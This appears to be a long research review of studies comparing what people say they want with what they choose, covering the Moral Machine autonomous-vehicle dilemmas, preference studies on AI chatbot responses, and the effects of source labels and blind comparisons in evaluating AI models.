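The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They objected mainly to the wording of the first study, which used "kill" in two answers but not in the third. They argued that the third answer could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then choose it. They also noted that for half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first.

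The new wording probably caused most of this drop, although the second study also recruited from a different panel and only in the United States. But the objection explains only part of the result, because a majority still chose the reworded answer for gender, fitness, status and age, even though it was not especially attractive.

The reply also argues that players who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the average. The arithmetic is right, since a player who ignores age saves the young about half the time. But the argument assumes that people who oppose ranking lives by age would also ignore age when forced to choose. They might just as well use it to break the tie. The site didn't tell them that ignoring a feature counted as a vote for equality.

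The team's best new evidence came from the optional page. After 13 decisions, players who agreed to help the researchers understand their choices saw nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant treating both equally. The team's reply gives the final positions for 585,531 users. The game had found strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding, and all four stayed strong on the sliders. The most common position was the middle for staying on course, pedestrians, fit people and women, which the game had found to be only weakly preferred. The two methods clearly differed only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the game but most often chose equality on the slider.

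The slider evidence is weaker than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Players may have adjusted it too little, as the casino gamblers did with their prices. Paulo and colleagues add that players may not have wanted to contradict their earlier decisions. The slider users were also self-selected and made up about a quarter of the 2.3 million participants in the original dataset.

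The team answers the first concern by noting that more than 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider. This isn't very reassuring, because a player who moved one of the nine sliders didn't necessarily think about the other eight. The starting estimates must also often have been wrong. Only two dilemmas were devoted to gender, so a player who ignored gender completely would still save the same sex both times in half of all sessions. The reply includes a stricter analysis of only the users who moved the slider in question, and the pattern was the same, but those users had also started from the estimate.

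It is also unclear what players thought the sliders were for. The 2018 paper says the sliders let people report how important they believed each dimension had been in their decisions, while the 2020 reply says they let people express how important each dimension should be. A player who remembers saving the children could leave the age slider near the baby as an honest report of their decisions, whatever they thought about how important age should be.

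These problems affect the nine results differently. The starting point and the wish to be consistent both pull players back towards their earlier choices. Players moved the status slider to the middle against that pull, so the gap on status is credible. On age, the result goes in the same direction as the pull, so the sliders can't show how many players would have chosen equality if they had started from the middle.

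### One accident or every accident

The two teams also asked different questions. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do in the accident on the screen, while Bigman and Gray asked how all self-driving cars should be programmed.

Someone can answer the Moral Machine and a direct survey differently without being inconsistent. Suppose the car must hit either a boy or an old man. A player may save the boy because one of them has to die and the boy has more of his life ahead of him. The same player may oppose a rule that makes every car do this, because old people would learn from it that their lives officially count for less, and cars would have to sort pedestrians by age. Neither objection comes up when the player is looking at a single drawing.

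Bigman and Gray use race, which the Moral Machine left out, to illustrate the danger of inferring rules from cases. If the site had made players choose between black and white characters, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. The reply concedes much of this for social status, saying that players' choices may show an implicit bias that they would be unhappy for cars to act on. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) goes further and argues that the game's framing ensures that people will make bad decisions.

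The difference between a case and a rule can't fully explain the disagreement. In Bigman and Gray's first study, both groups answered questions about rules, and the results changed when the only difference was whether people could choose equal treatment. The Moral Machine and the survey differed both in what they asked and in which answers they allowed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show people individual accidents and let them answer "equally". The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues came close by offering a coin flip. Most answers still favoured one patient, which suggests that people are more willing to rank individuals in a particular case than to write the ranking into a rule. But the kidney patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant to treatment, so the comparison with car accidents is loose.

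The game also shows how people trade one priority off against another, which the survey does not. Most people in the survey wanted to save more lives, and a substantial minority wanted to save the young, but those answers don't show whether they would save one child or two elderly people. A designer who has to settle such conflicts would learn more from the game, provided that age is a legitimate consideration.

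Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote, a car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives against each other by personal characteristics.

### What does "equally" mean?

If a dilemma says that one of two people must die, the car can't treat them equally by sparing both. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that participants could have understood the equal treatment answer in at least two ways. The car could disregard who the people are and follow some other rule, such as staying on course, or it could choose at random. If the choice is between three people and one, a random choice kills the three half of the time. In the first survey, 39.7% wanted larger and smaller groups treated equally, while only 0.3% wanted to save the smaller group. Some of the 39.7% may have endorsed equal treatment without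 thinking about who would die.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tested what happens when the equal answer is concrete. Bigman had also co-written the original criticism. They argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality alone doesn't determine what the car should do, so it needs a second rule. Their 102 participants each answered nine questions, three about age, three about gender and three about status. The third answer was always an impartial rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The alternating rule said explicitly that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

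People chose the impartial answer 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age. In the remaining 58.8% of answers about age, they saved the young. Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, at 76.1% across the three dilemmas, followed by random choice at 67.0% and alternation at 61.1%.

Paulo and colleagues think the more concrete wording may explain the low figure for age. This is plausible because people can read "equally" as any rule they find acceptable, but to select "choose at random" they have to accept that the child will die half of the time. However, they didn't test the old and new wordings side by side, and their sample was small, so the figure for age could be off by nearly ten points in either direction.

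Other studies found more support for leaving the outcome to chance. Paulo and colleagues report that participants in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) preferred random outcomes in both hypothetical decisions and decisions with real incentives. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on crashes that set one life against many, and found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. That finding is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's second study, in which 81.6% wanted cars to save more lives. The results may differ because the experiments made people think about fairness between people inside and outside the car, while the survey question was only about the number of lives saved.

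The way a dilemma is illustrated can also affect people's answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed participants traffic dilemmas as either simple black-and-white drawings or 3D animations, and asked which considerations mattered. Those who saw the animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability, and less to damage to the car. The two formats differed in movement, colour, depth and background detail, so we can't tell which of these was responsible.

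### How much disagreement is left?

The conflict looks larger than it is because the survey reports percentages of people, while the Moral Machine reports average marginal effects. Suppose that everyone who wants equal treatment ignores age in the game, and that everyone else always saves the young. The effect of age would then equal the share of people who want to save the young. That share was about 39% in Bigman and Gray's second study, so the effect could be at most about 39 points. It would be smaller if those people sometimes chose on another basis, such as who was crossing on a red light.

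| Preference | Effect in the Moral Machine (points) | Most that the reworded 2020 survey allows | Most that the 2025 survey allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 49 | 39 | 59 |
| Higher over lower status | 35 | 15 | 26 |
| Fit over unfit | 16 | 11 | not asked |
| Women over men | 12 | 7 | 10 |

The game and the surveys hardly conflict on gender. If about one player in eight always saved women and the rest ignored gender, the game would produce an effect of 12 points. That is close to the range consistent with both surveys, and the difference could easily come from comparing volunteers around the world with small paid panels. The gap between 87.7% and 97.9% is between two versions of the survey, not between the survey and the game. The results for fitness look similar.

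For status, by contrast, the effect in the game exceeds the largest effect consistent with either survey, by 20 points in one case and 9 in the other. The slider results point the same way, and sliders have different weaknesses from surveys, so many players probably favoured high-status characters while clicking but would reject a rule that did so. A developer deciding how to program a car should trust the direct answers about status, though the clicks are still useful for studying bias.

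The size of the age effect remains unresolved. The first survey's wording allows an effect of only about 22 points, the reworded version 39, and the 2025 version 59, so whether the game's 49 is far too high or quite believable depends on which alternative people were given. The sliders can't settle this because of their starting positions. The evidence suggests that a large minority, and possibly a majority, would have cars protect the young, but the number depends heavily on the alternative a researcher offers. Awad and colleagues allowed for this in their reply, suggesting that the two methods might be eliciting different parts of preferences that people have yet to settle.

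### From averages to benchmarks

Researchers have treated the game's results as a description of what people want. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.25 million choices from 1.3 million players to model each player's preferences, then combined the models so that a machine could decide new dilemmas by a simulated vote. Bigman and Gray later questioned this kind of step from cases to a rule. The game gave players no way to express a wish for equal treatment, so the simulated vote can't include one.

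Nine averages also don't show how features interact. For example, a preference for the young might weaken when the young person has crossed on a red light. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used the dataset to look for factors that simple models miss, and notes that even a basic description of the dilemmas yields more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations of features.

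Researchers have since used the averages to evaluate language models. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country scores for number, age and status to audit robots controlled by a language model, in dilemmas where the stakes are high but nobody dies. Mexico's score for favouring higher status is 0.63 and Japan's is 0.37, on a scale from the weakest to the strongest preference of any country. The audit therefore includes the preference for higher status, the one preference that the game's own players rejected on the sliders, and applies it to a different kind of machine and different stakes.

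*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Moral Machine a validated instrument and tests language models on 10,000 of its dilemmas. It measures a model's alignment with people as the distance between the model's nine effects and the human ones, with smaller distances counted as better. A model that matched the human averages on everything else but gave no weight to social status would be 0.35 away from a perfect score, and would score better if it favoured saving executives over homeless people.

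## Do people choose the AI responses they say they want?

Apart from the sliders, the Moral Machine dispute relied on comparing one group's choices with another group's survey answers. A cleaner test records what people say they want and then what those same people pick or rate highly. Several recent studies do this with AI systems. Most find a gap, though usually a modest one, and their explanations for it differ.

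### A written instruction against a record of choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, reports the most controlled comparison. Its 267 American participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times. While able to review those choices, each participant wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. The researchers gave the instruction to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the first 13 choices to another, and had both predict the later choices.

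Participants had a financial reason to write their instruction carefully. Each received $5 for finishing, plus the winnings from one randomly drawn lottery. There was a three in four chance that an AI agent had picked that lottery for them, based on their choices, their instruction, or whichever of the two they had told it to use.

The copy given the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, the copy given the instruction predicted 71%, and a copy given no information about the person predicted 65%. The instruction therefore improved accuracy by six percentage points and the choices by nine. Over 13 lotteries, that three-point difference comes to about 0.4 of a choice.

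Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the whole instruction, as long as they were hard enough to be informative. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, raised accuracy only to 68%, because most people answer those the same way.

Written instructions can work better than the ones participants wrote. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write an instruction based on each person's 13 choices, and a copy of Claude working from that text alone got 73%. These instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own and used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people preferred "highest" and "chance". Another model, GPT-5.4, wrote instructions that worked no better than the human ones, so not all language models write better instructions than people do.

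The gap was largest among people whose choices violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which should not change the preference under that theory. Economists call reversals like this Allais-type patterns, and the first 13 lotteries gave each participant four opportunities to show one. Among people who showed none, the instruction did about as well as the choices, and each reversal widened the gap by about 1.5 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more to explain, because they would need to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much risk they like. Careless clicking is a poor explanation for the wider gap, even though it also produces reversals, because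 random choices are hard to predict from any information and should have narrowed the gap.

Participants were bad at telling which source would serve them better. Excluding those for whom the two did equally well, 56% told the agent to use the more accurate one, which isn't reliably better than chance. Most participants chose the source they expected to do better, but they expected a much bigger difference than there was. This is a harsh test, though, because the two copies of Claude made different predictions for only about three in 13 lotteries, so which source was more accurate for a given person could depend on one or two choices.

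### Priorities first, conversations second

Lotteries are easier to describe than chatbot responses because participants saw each lottery's average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes on screen. The main evidence about chatbot responses comes from the PRISM dataset.

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* about the qualities they prioritised in AI responses, then invited them to talk to language models. Most held about six short conversations. Participants opened some conversations with a message about anything they liked, and others with one about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models out of 21 replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite reply on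 the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. The reasons they gave for their choices correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the topics, the models or the task design might be responsible.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues examined the link more closely, using 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 of the participants. They compared only replies to the same message, so that an interesting question or a generous rater couldn't distort the results. They measured how far above or below their own average each person had ranked the importance of a quality, such as creativity, because people call almost everything important. They tested whether people who gave a quality a high priority also gave more credit to replies that had it.

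The answer depended on how they measured the quality.

| How the quality was measured | What this means for "factual and informative" | Extra rating points |
|---|---|---|
| A text measure chosen by the researchers | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features combined | Features weighted by how well they predict how factual people found their favourite replies | 0.33 |
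| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found replies from the same model | 0.85 |

The last column shows roughly how many more points a person gave for a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality if the priority they gave it was also one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The 0.85 is clearly above zero, but small compared with the 52-point span of ratings in a typical conversation. The 0.33 is too uncertain to tell apart from either of the other two.

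The zero is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the text measures were poor. The density of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a reply, and the number of cautious phrases had no relation to how safe they found it. A person can consistently care about safety and give no credit for stock disclaimers.

Other people's perceptions have a different weakness, because they could reflect a model's general quality. Participants who found a model factual usually also found it helpful, fluent and creative. Chen and colleagues therefore matched each priority with the wrong quality, such as a person's priority for safety with a model's reputation for creativity, and the alignment disappeared. When they kept the right pairs and removed the effect of general quality, the alignment fell to 0.29 but stayed above zero. So people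 do slightly reward the qualities they say they value, when other people judge which models have them.

### Asking for shorter answers

Length had the largest effect on scores, but the survey didn't ask about it. A reply that was one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI subtracted 2.1. Cautious phrases made practically no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. The result for cautious phrases is weak evidence about warnings in something like the fasting plan, because counting phrases doesn't distinguish apt warnings from routine ones.

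Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying the ratings. The replies still varied in length, with a median of 57 words. The preference for longer replies was therefore for something like 80 words over 40, and it may not extend to replies of 800 words.

Although the survey never asked about length, many participants raised it in written comments after their conversations. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and at least one for shorter answers from 7%. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings, even when the analysis counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities for the seven surveyed qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length.

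The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in every conversation would rate long and short replies about the same, while someone who asked in one conversation out of five would still rate longer replies about four points higher. A reader can find one answer padded and still prefer it to another that leaves something out, so asking for shorter answers while rating longer ones higher needn't be hypocrisy. Puzzlingly, a request had no detectable relation to the ratings in the conversation that prompted it. The software that searched the comments missed most requests, especially indirect ones, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

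None of this helped much in predicting individual choices. A model that knew nothing about the participant ranked pairs of replies correctly 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding stated priorities, and none detectably improved its accuracy. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, which came from either written feedback from other conversations or a person's record of liking particular models. A better model that used no personal information gained 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from personal data.

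Chen and colleagues estimated that people differ a lot in how much weight they give to length. If that weight follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies. But six conversations are too few to tell whether a particular person does. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately, the correlation between the halves was only 0.02 on average. In their simulations, real differences of the estimated size produced correlations about this low with so little data.

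### Which emails do people want help with?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a much starker gap. They studied when an email program should offer to draft a reply. Fifty people who handle email at work read pairs of invented situations and picked the one in which they would rather have an AI write the draft. The 16 situations covered every combination of urgent or not, laborious or quick to answer, more or less important sender, and routine or novel request. After making 15 choices, each participant ranked these four features by how much they had mattered.

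People ranked urgency highest on average (2.06), but they chose urgent situations no more often than others. The best predictor of their choices was effort, which had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly they preferred a situation.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Effort was a close second in the rankings, at 2.18, so participants didn't overlook it. The urgency result is also an average over only 16 situations. People wanted AI help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones. Urgency may make someone more willing to hand over a routine reply but less willing to hand over a delicate one, and these effects could cancel out in the average even if urgency matters a great deal to that person. The study was too small to confirm or rule out this pattern.

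The researchers also turned the rankings into a rule for predicting choices, with 40% of the weight on urgency and 30% on effort. The rule predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, fewer than a rule that gave all four features equal weight (58.9%). A rule with no weight on urgency and 55% on effort got 61.3% right, or 27 more choices than the ranking rule. Lai and colleagues derived that rule from the same 750 choices they tested it on, so the comparison is partly circular. Still, a statistical model tested on choices it hadn't seen also beat the ranking rule, with 60.5%.

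The participants' explanations are the best evidence of misperception. While choosing, they mentioned urgency in 20% of their reasons. Looking back at the end, 66% of participants mentioned urgency and only 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them directly.

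### Ninety choices or a survey about taste?

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) hired 60 readers to fill in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, and then to make 100 choices between pairs of literary passages, each about 150 words long. The survey came first in case the passages changed people's ideas about their own taste. Models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy. Models that used the survey answers mostly scored between 50% and 63%, and Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences had limited value.

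This comparison is biased in favour of the choices, because the researchers checked each model ten times during training against the ten test choices and kept its best score. Someone who took a ten-question true-or-false quiz ten times by guessing would average about 74% on their best attempt. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the inflation here must be smaller, but it could still account for much of the 75.8%. A simple logistic regression on the reader's own choices, without this selection, scored about 62%.

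A fairer comparison within the study used one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to predict a reader's choices from either their survey answers or a profile that another model had written after seeing 90 of their choices. The accuracy was 61.4% in both cases, so the survey was as useful as 90 choices, at least for a language model. The result doesn't show how much the personal information helped, because the researchers didn't test how well o4-mini could predict individual readers' choices without it.

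### Ratings of an AI teammate

In one study, people's ratings of their AI partners predicted which partner they preferred far better than objective measures of the game did. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which they and an AI partner caught moving targets for points. Each player tried two of five versions of the partner, rated both on statements such as "The bot was fun to play with", and then had to say which one they preferred. They did this once with few targets and once with many. The ratings predicted 84% of the choices with few targets and 81% with many. Objective measures, such as the scores and how often the AI took a target the player was chasing, predicted 62%.

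Unlike the other studies, Mayer and colleagues asked people about two particular partners just after the game, when saying that one was more fun is close to naming a favourite. Similarly, the reasons PRISM participants gave for choosing a reply were closely related to how well they thought it had done on the quality in question, but hardly related to its measurable features. These reports describe an experience accurately enough, but they don't show that people could have said beforehand what they would like.

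The goal of the game was a high team score, and when there were few targets on the screen, the highest-scoring teams had an AI that ignored what the human was doing. Players chose that version in only 20% of its comparisons. They preferred AI partners that left the player's targets alone and scored about as many points as the player did. Before playing, they might well have stated a different preference.

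### Why statements and choices differ

The most familiar explanation is that people have poor insight into what influences them. The email results support this best, since urgency became more prominent when participants looked back. The PRISM results fit less well, because people who asked for shorter answers did give length less credit, which would be surprising if they had no idea what influenced them. Morris and colleagues also collected accurate self-reports about homes, which count against a general lack of insight.

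People may also know what they like without being able to put it into words. This seems to be the main problem with the lotteries, where better-written instructions almost closed the gap. With creative work, even well-written instructions may not be enough. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with judgments of them such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances. They used language models to search for written criteria that would predict the judgments, and compared the results with a model trained directly on the texts. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In a group of fields that included creative writing and peer review, the figure was as low as 61%. The study used machine-generated criteria and the preferences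 of whole communities, so it didn't test whether people can describe their own taste. But if an extensive automated search can't fully describe a preference, a reader filling in a survey probably can't either.

Mismatched measures explain much of the apparent gap in PRISM. When Chen and colleagues replaced text measures with other people's perceptions, alignment rose from zero to 0.85. Mismatched measures may also have affected the literary survey, which asked how much readers value a gripping plot and rich characters, because a 150-word passage can barely show either.

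People's preferences also depend on context. PRISM participants valued length more when the subject was controversial and when their own message was long, and they penalised refusals less on controversial subjects. Someone who says they like short answers may be thinking of recipes, and then want a full answer about abortion. To answer a survey question about AI models in general, that person has to average over situations they may never have compared.

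If someone chooses erratically, even a perfect description of their priorities will predict their choices badly, and this noise is easy to mistake for poor insight. Participants in the email study made only 15 choices each, and priorities can shift between days, as they did in the kidney-allocation study. A useful check is to compare how well a person's earlier choices and their statements predict their later choices. With the lotteries, earlier choices predicted better by three points. In PRISM, a person's ratings from other conversations improved predictions no more than their written comments did, and with the literary passages the fairer comparison was a tie. Where past choices predict no better than statements, a failed prediction is weak evidence that the statement was inaccurate.

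On this evidence, crude measures and small samples probably account for more of the gap than self-deception does. The email study is the main exception, but it was small.

### Could the choice be the mistake?

All of these studies treat the choice or rating as correct, and judge a person's statement by how well it predicts that choice or rating. This also favours past choices as predictors, because they come from the same kind of task as the choices being predicted. But people can choose badly by their own standards. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and prefer responses that agree with them. Suppose someone says accuracy matters most to them, then picks a confident answer that happens to be false. They misjudged the answer, but they may still sincerely value accuracy most. A developer who trusted the choice over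 the statement would train the assistant to sound confident.

Kirk and colleagues raise the related problem that people may want things that are bad for them because they are short-sighted or lack information. Their example is wanting an AI that seems human despite evidence of harm. Ellis and Huang avoided most of these complications by using lotteries. They point out that when people act on impulse or say what sounds respectable, it may be unclear what they truly want.

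What people say they want isn't always a better guide than what they choose, however. A manager who learns that they mostly want help with laborious emails might accept that. Even the preference for longer replies may be reasonable. When the typical reply has 57 words, a longer one has room for more information. PRISM participants found longer replies more informative, but nobody checked the facts in those replies, so we don't know whether the participants were right.

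When people's choices conflict with what they say they want, a researcher could find out which is mistaken by showing them the conflict and asking which they stand by. None of the studies described here did this, though the Moral Machine's sliders came close for social status. A chatbot that interviews people could do it routinely.

AI models already have to settle conflicts between what people say they want and what they choose. Ellis and Huang gave some agents a participant's instruction and past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two assistants with the same information about a person would therefore differ in how often they overruled that person's instruction.

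## What does hiding the answer until after the choice change?

Knowing a company's name or which response most people picked can sway someone who is comparing two chatbot responses. Delayed revelation withholds such facts until the person has answered. A task can withhold four kinds of fact, and withholding each one prevents a different bias.

| What the task holds back | What people might do if they saw it first | Example |
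|---|---|---|
| Which model or person produced each option | Judge the name instead of the text | A blind test of two chatbots |
| How other people answered | Follow the majority | A panel whose members answer alone first |
| The correct answer | Repeat it, or use it to work out later answers | Guessing which of two texts an AI wrote |
| The player's own profile so far | Choose whatever fits the profile, or whatever would improve it | The Moral Machine's summary after 13 dilemmas |

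The correct answer matters only in tasks about beliefs. In the Moral Machine, players saw their profile only after making their decisions, so it couldn't influence those decisions. It could still influence the slider answers that followed, because the sliders started at an estimate of the profile.

### How far does a label move ratings?

The cleanest experiments on source labels show everyone the same text and change only the stated author. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, had people rate dating advice written by ChatGPT. Some participants knew that ChatGPT had written it, while others thought it came from another online worker. Those who knew gave it lower ratings for quality (5.41 against 5.74), effectiveness (5.30 against 5.85) and authenticity (5.02 against 5.78).

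In another of their studies, participants saw no labels and rated ChatGPT's advice higher than advice written by online workers, by 1.04 points for quality and 0.39 for authenticity. So the label had about a third as much effect as the text on quality ratings, but about twice as much on authenticity ratings. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) included a group that saw no label, which made it possible to tell whether an "AI" label lowers ratings or a "human" label raises them. In the study, 505 people in the United States rated the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a custom must be good because it is old. Flawed comments averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got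 similar ratings whatever the label.

Most of the harm to people's judgement therefore came from the human label, which made them more lenient towards bad arguments. Whether an argument is fallacious doesn't depend on who wrote it, so we know that the people who saw the human label judged worse. Dating advice has no comparable standard of correctness, so a label effect alone doesn't show which group of raters was closer to the truth.

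The effect of labels varies a lot between tasks. In *Human or machine?*, translations scored 12.35 out of 15 with an AI label and 13.67 with a human one. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference for short stories, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. With only about 85 readers per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point.

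*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* gives stronger evidence that the effect is small. AI-written political messages moved readers' support for a policy by almost 10 points out of 100, and using an AI label instead of a human label changed this by only about one point, which could be chance. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* found an effect in the opposite direction, with people assessing Olympic events slightly more confident when the information they received was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert.

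*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that in most of this research, participants report their opinion after reading or looking, so researchers can't tell whether the label changed what they perceived or only what they were willing to say. This matters little for a blind comparison, because hiding the name prevents both effects.

### Testing whether users really preferred GPT-4o

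When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o, and many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back about a day later. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website where people could test which model they preferred. Users chose to play 5, 10 or 20 rounds. In each round they saw two responses to the same prompt, without the models' names, and picked one. They learned which model they had favoured only at the end.

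Hiding the models' names until after the choice mattered because someone angry about losing GPT-4o might have voted against anything labelled GPT-5. But the shortest version of the game, with five rounds, gives a very noisy result. A person with no preference, picking at random, would choose the same model at least four times in 38% of games. One model would get at least 80% of the choices by chance in 11% of ten-round games and 1% of twenty-round games.

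The two models write differently, so users could easily tell them apart even with the names hidden. The developer therefore instructed both to give short answers without formatting. This made the models harder to identify but also changed what people were comparing. VentureBeat quotes a complaint that a friendly little paragraph had become a single sentence. If both models have to be brief, the test can't measure how much people missed the longer, warmer answers.

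The results are also hard to interpret because they came from users who posted them on social media. People had the most reason to share a result that surprised them or supported a point they wanted to make. A slight majority of those who posted had preferred GPT-5. But if all players had split evenly, and those who favoured GPT-5 were one and a half times as likely to post, 60% of the posts would have favoured GPT-5.

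In a second blind test, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, left the models' styles unchanged. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote their own prompts on subjects such as life advice and venting, and compared the two models in 850 conversations. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest ties. Surge AI describes this as a clear preference for GPT-4o, but the margin of error on the five-point gap is more than six points. Evaluators praised GPT-4o's emojis and human-sounding phrases, which suggests that style is part of what people like about a model. The two tests differed in their topics and participants as well as in formatting, so formatting may not explain why different models came out ahead.

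Instead of suppressing style, a leaderboard can adjust for it after people vote. Arena, the public voting site formerly called LM Arena, and the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* both do this. They add features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate how well each AI model would do with style held constant. People then see natural responses, but the adjustment has a similar drawback to the developer's instruction. If a list makes a recipe easier to follow, adjusting for lists removes a real advantage. The adjustment also can't make a vote blind if the voter recognised the model.

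### Arena's blind votes

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the site reveals their names after the user votes for the better answer. The user can then continue the same conversation, but Arena draws two new anonymous models after each vote. People can also compare two models they select by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the public rankings.

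Users can try to learn a model's identity before they choose by asking its name. In July 2025, LMArena strengthened a filter that uses a language model to find and discard such conversations (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The site began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026.

A filter for direct questions doesn't catch subtler clues, and an Arena experiment suggests that these clues matter. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of single-model chats into blind battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models had an advantage in these battles if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

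There are three possible reasons. Users may have recognised the company's style, they may have chosen its model because they already liked that style, or a reply may fit better after earlier replies in the same style. Only the first means that the blinding failed. Arena now estimates the advantage and removes it when calculating the rankings, which corrects the average but not individual votes.

### When people supply the missing name

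People often guess who wrote an unlabelled text. In the experiment on political messages, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

People's guesses about whether a human made a picture are related to which pictures they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public quiz in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human, and then named their favourite. The 9,152 people in the analysis were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures.

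People may take beauty as a sign of a human artist, or they may enjoy a picture more once they believe a human made it. The quiz data can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, people still prefer human work when the source is hidden, but they apply that preference to whatever looks human.

Writing style can have the same effect. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum, and showed it to 285 people. Without labels, readers still rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, and correct labels added little to the difference.

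Readers may have rated the AI-style advice lower because they recognised the style, or because they found it less readable. A blind comparison is fair only in the second case. Labels still affected the ratings, since readers rated the AI-style advice higher for quality and for fitting the situation when it appeared under an expert's name than when it had no label.

### When the source is part of the preference

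Hiding who produced a response keeps people's prejudices about the source from affecting their choice, but it also excludes good reasons to care about the source. People may trust one company with their private data and not another. A reader who can't check a medical claim is also right to consider whether a doctor made it.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine painful events, such as a father's death, and draw a caring response from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". Participants chose the human deck more often but rated the AI responses higher.

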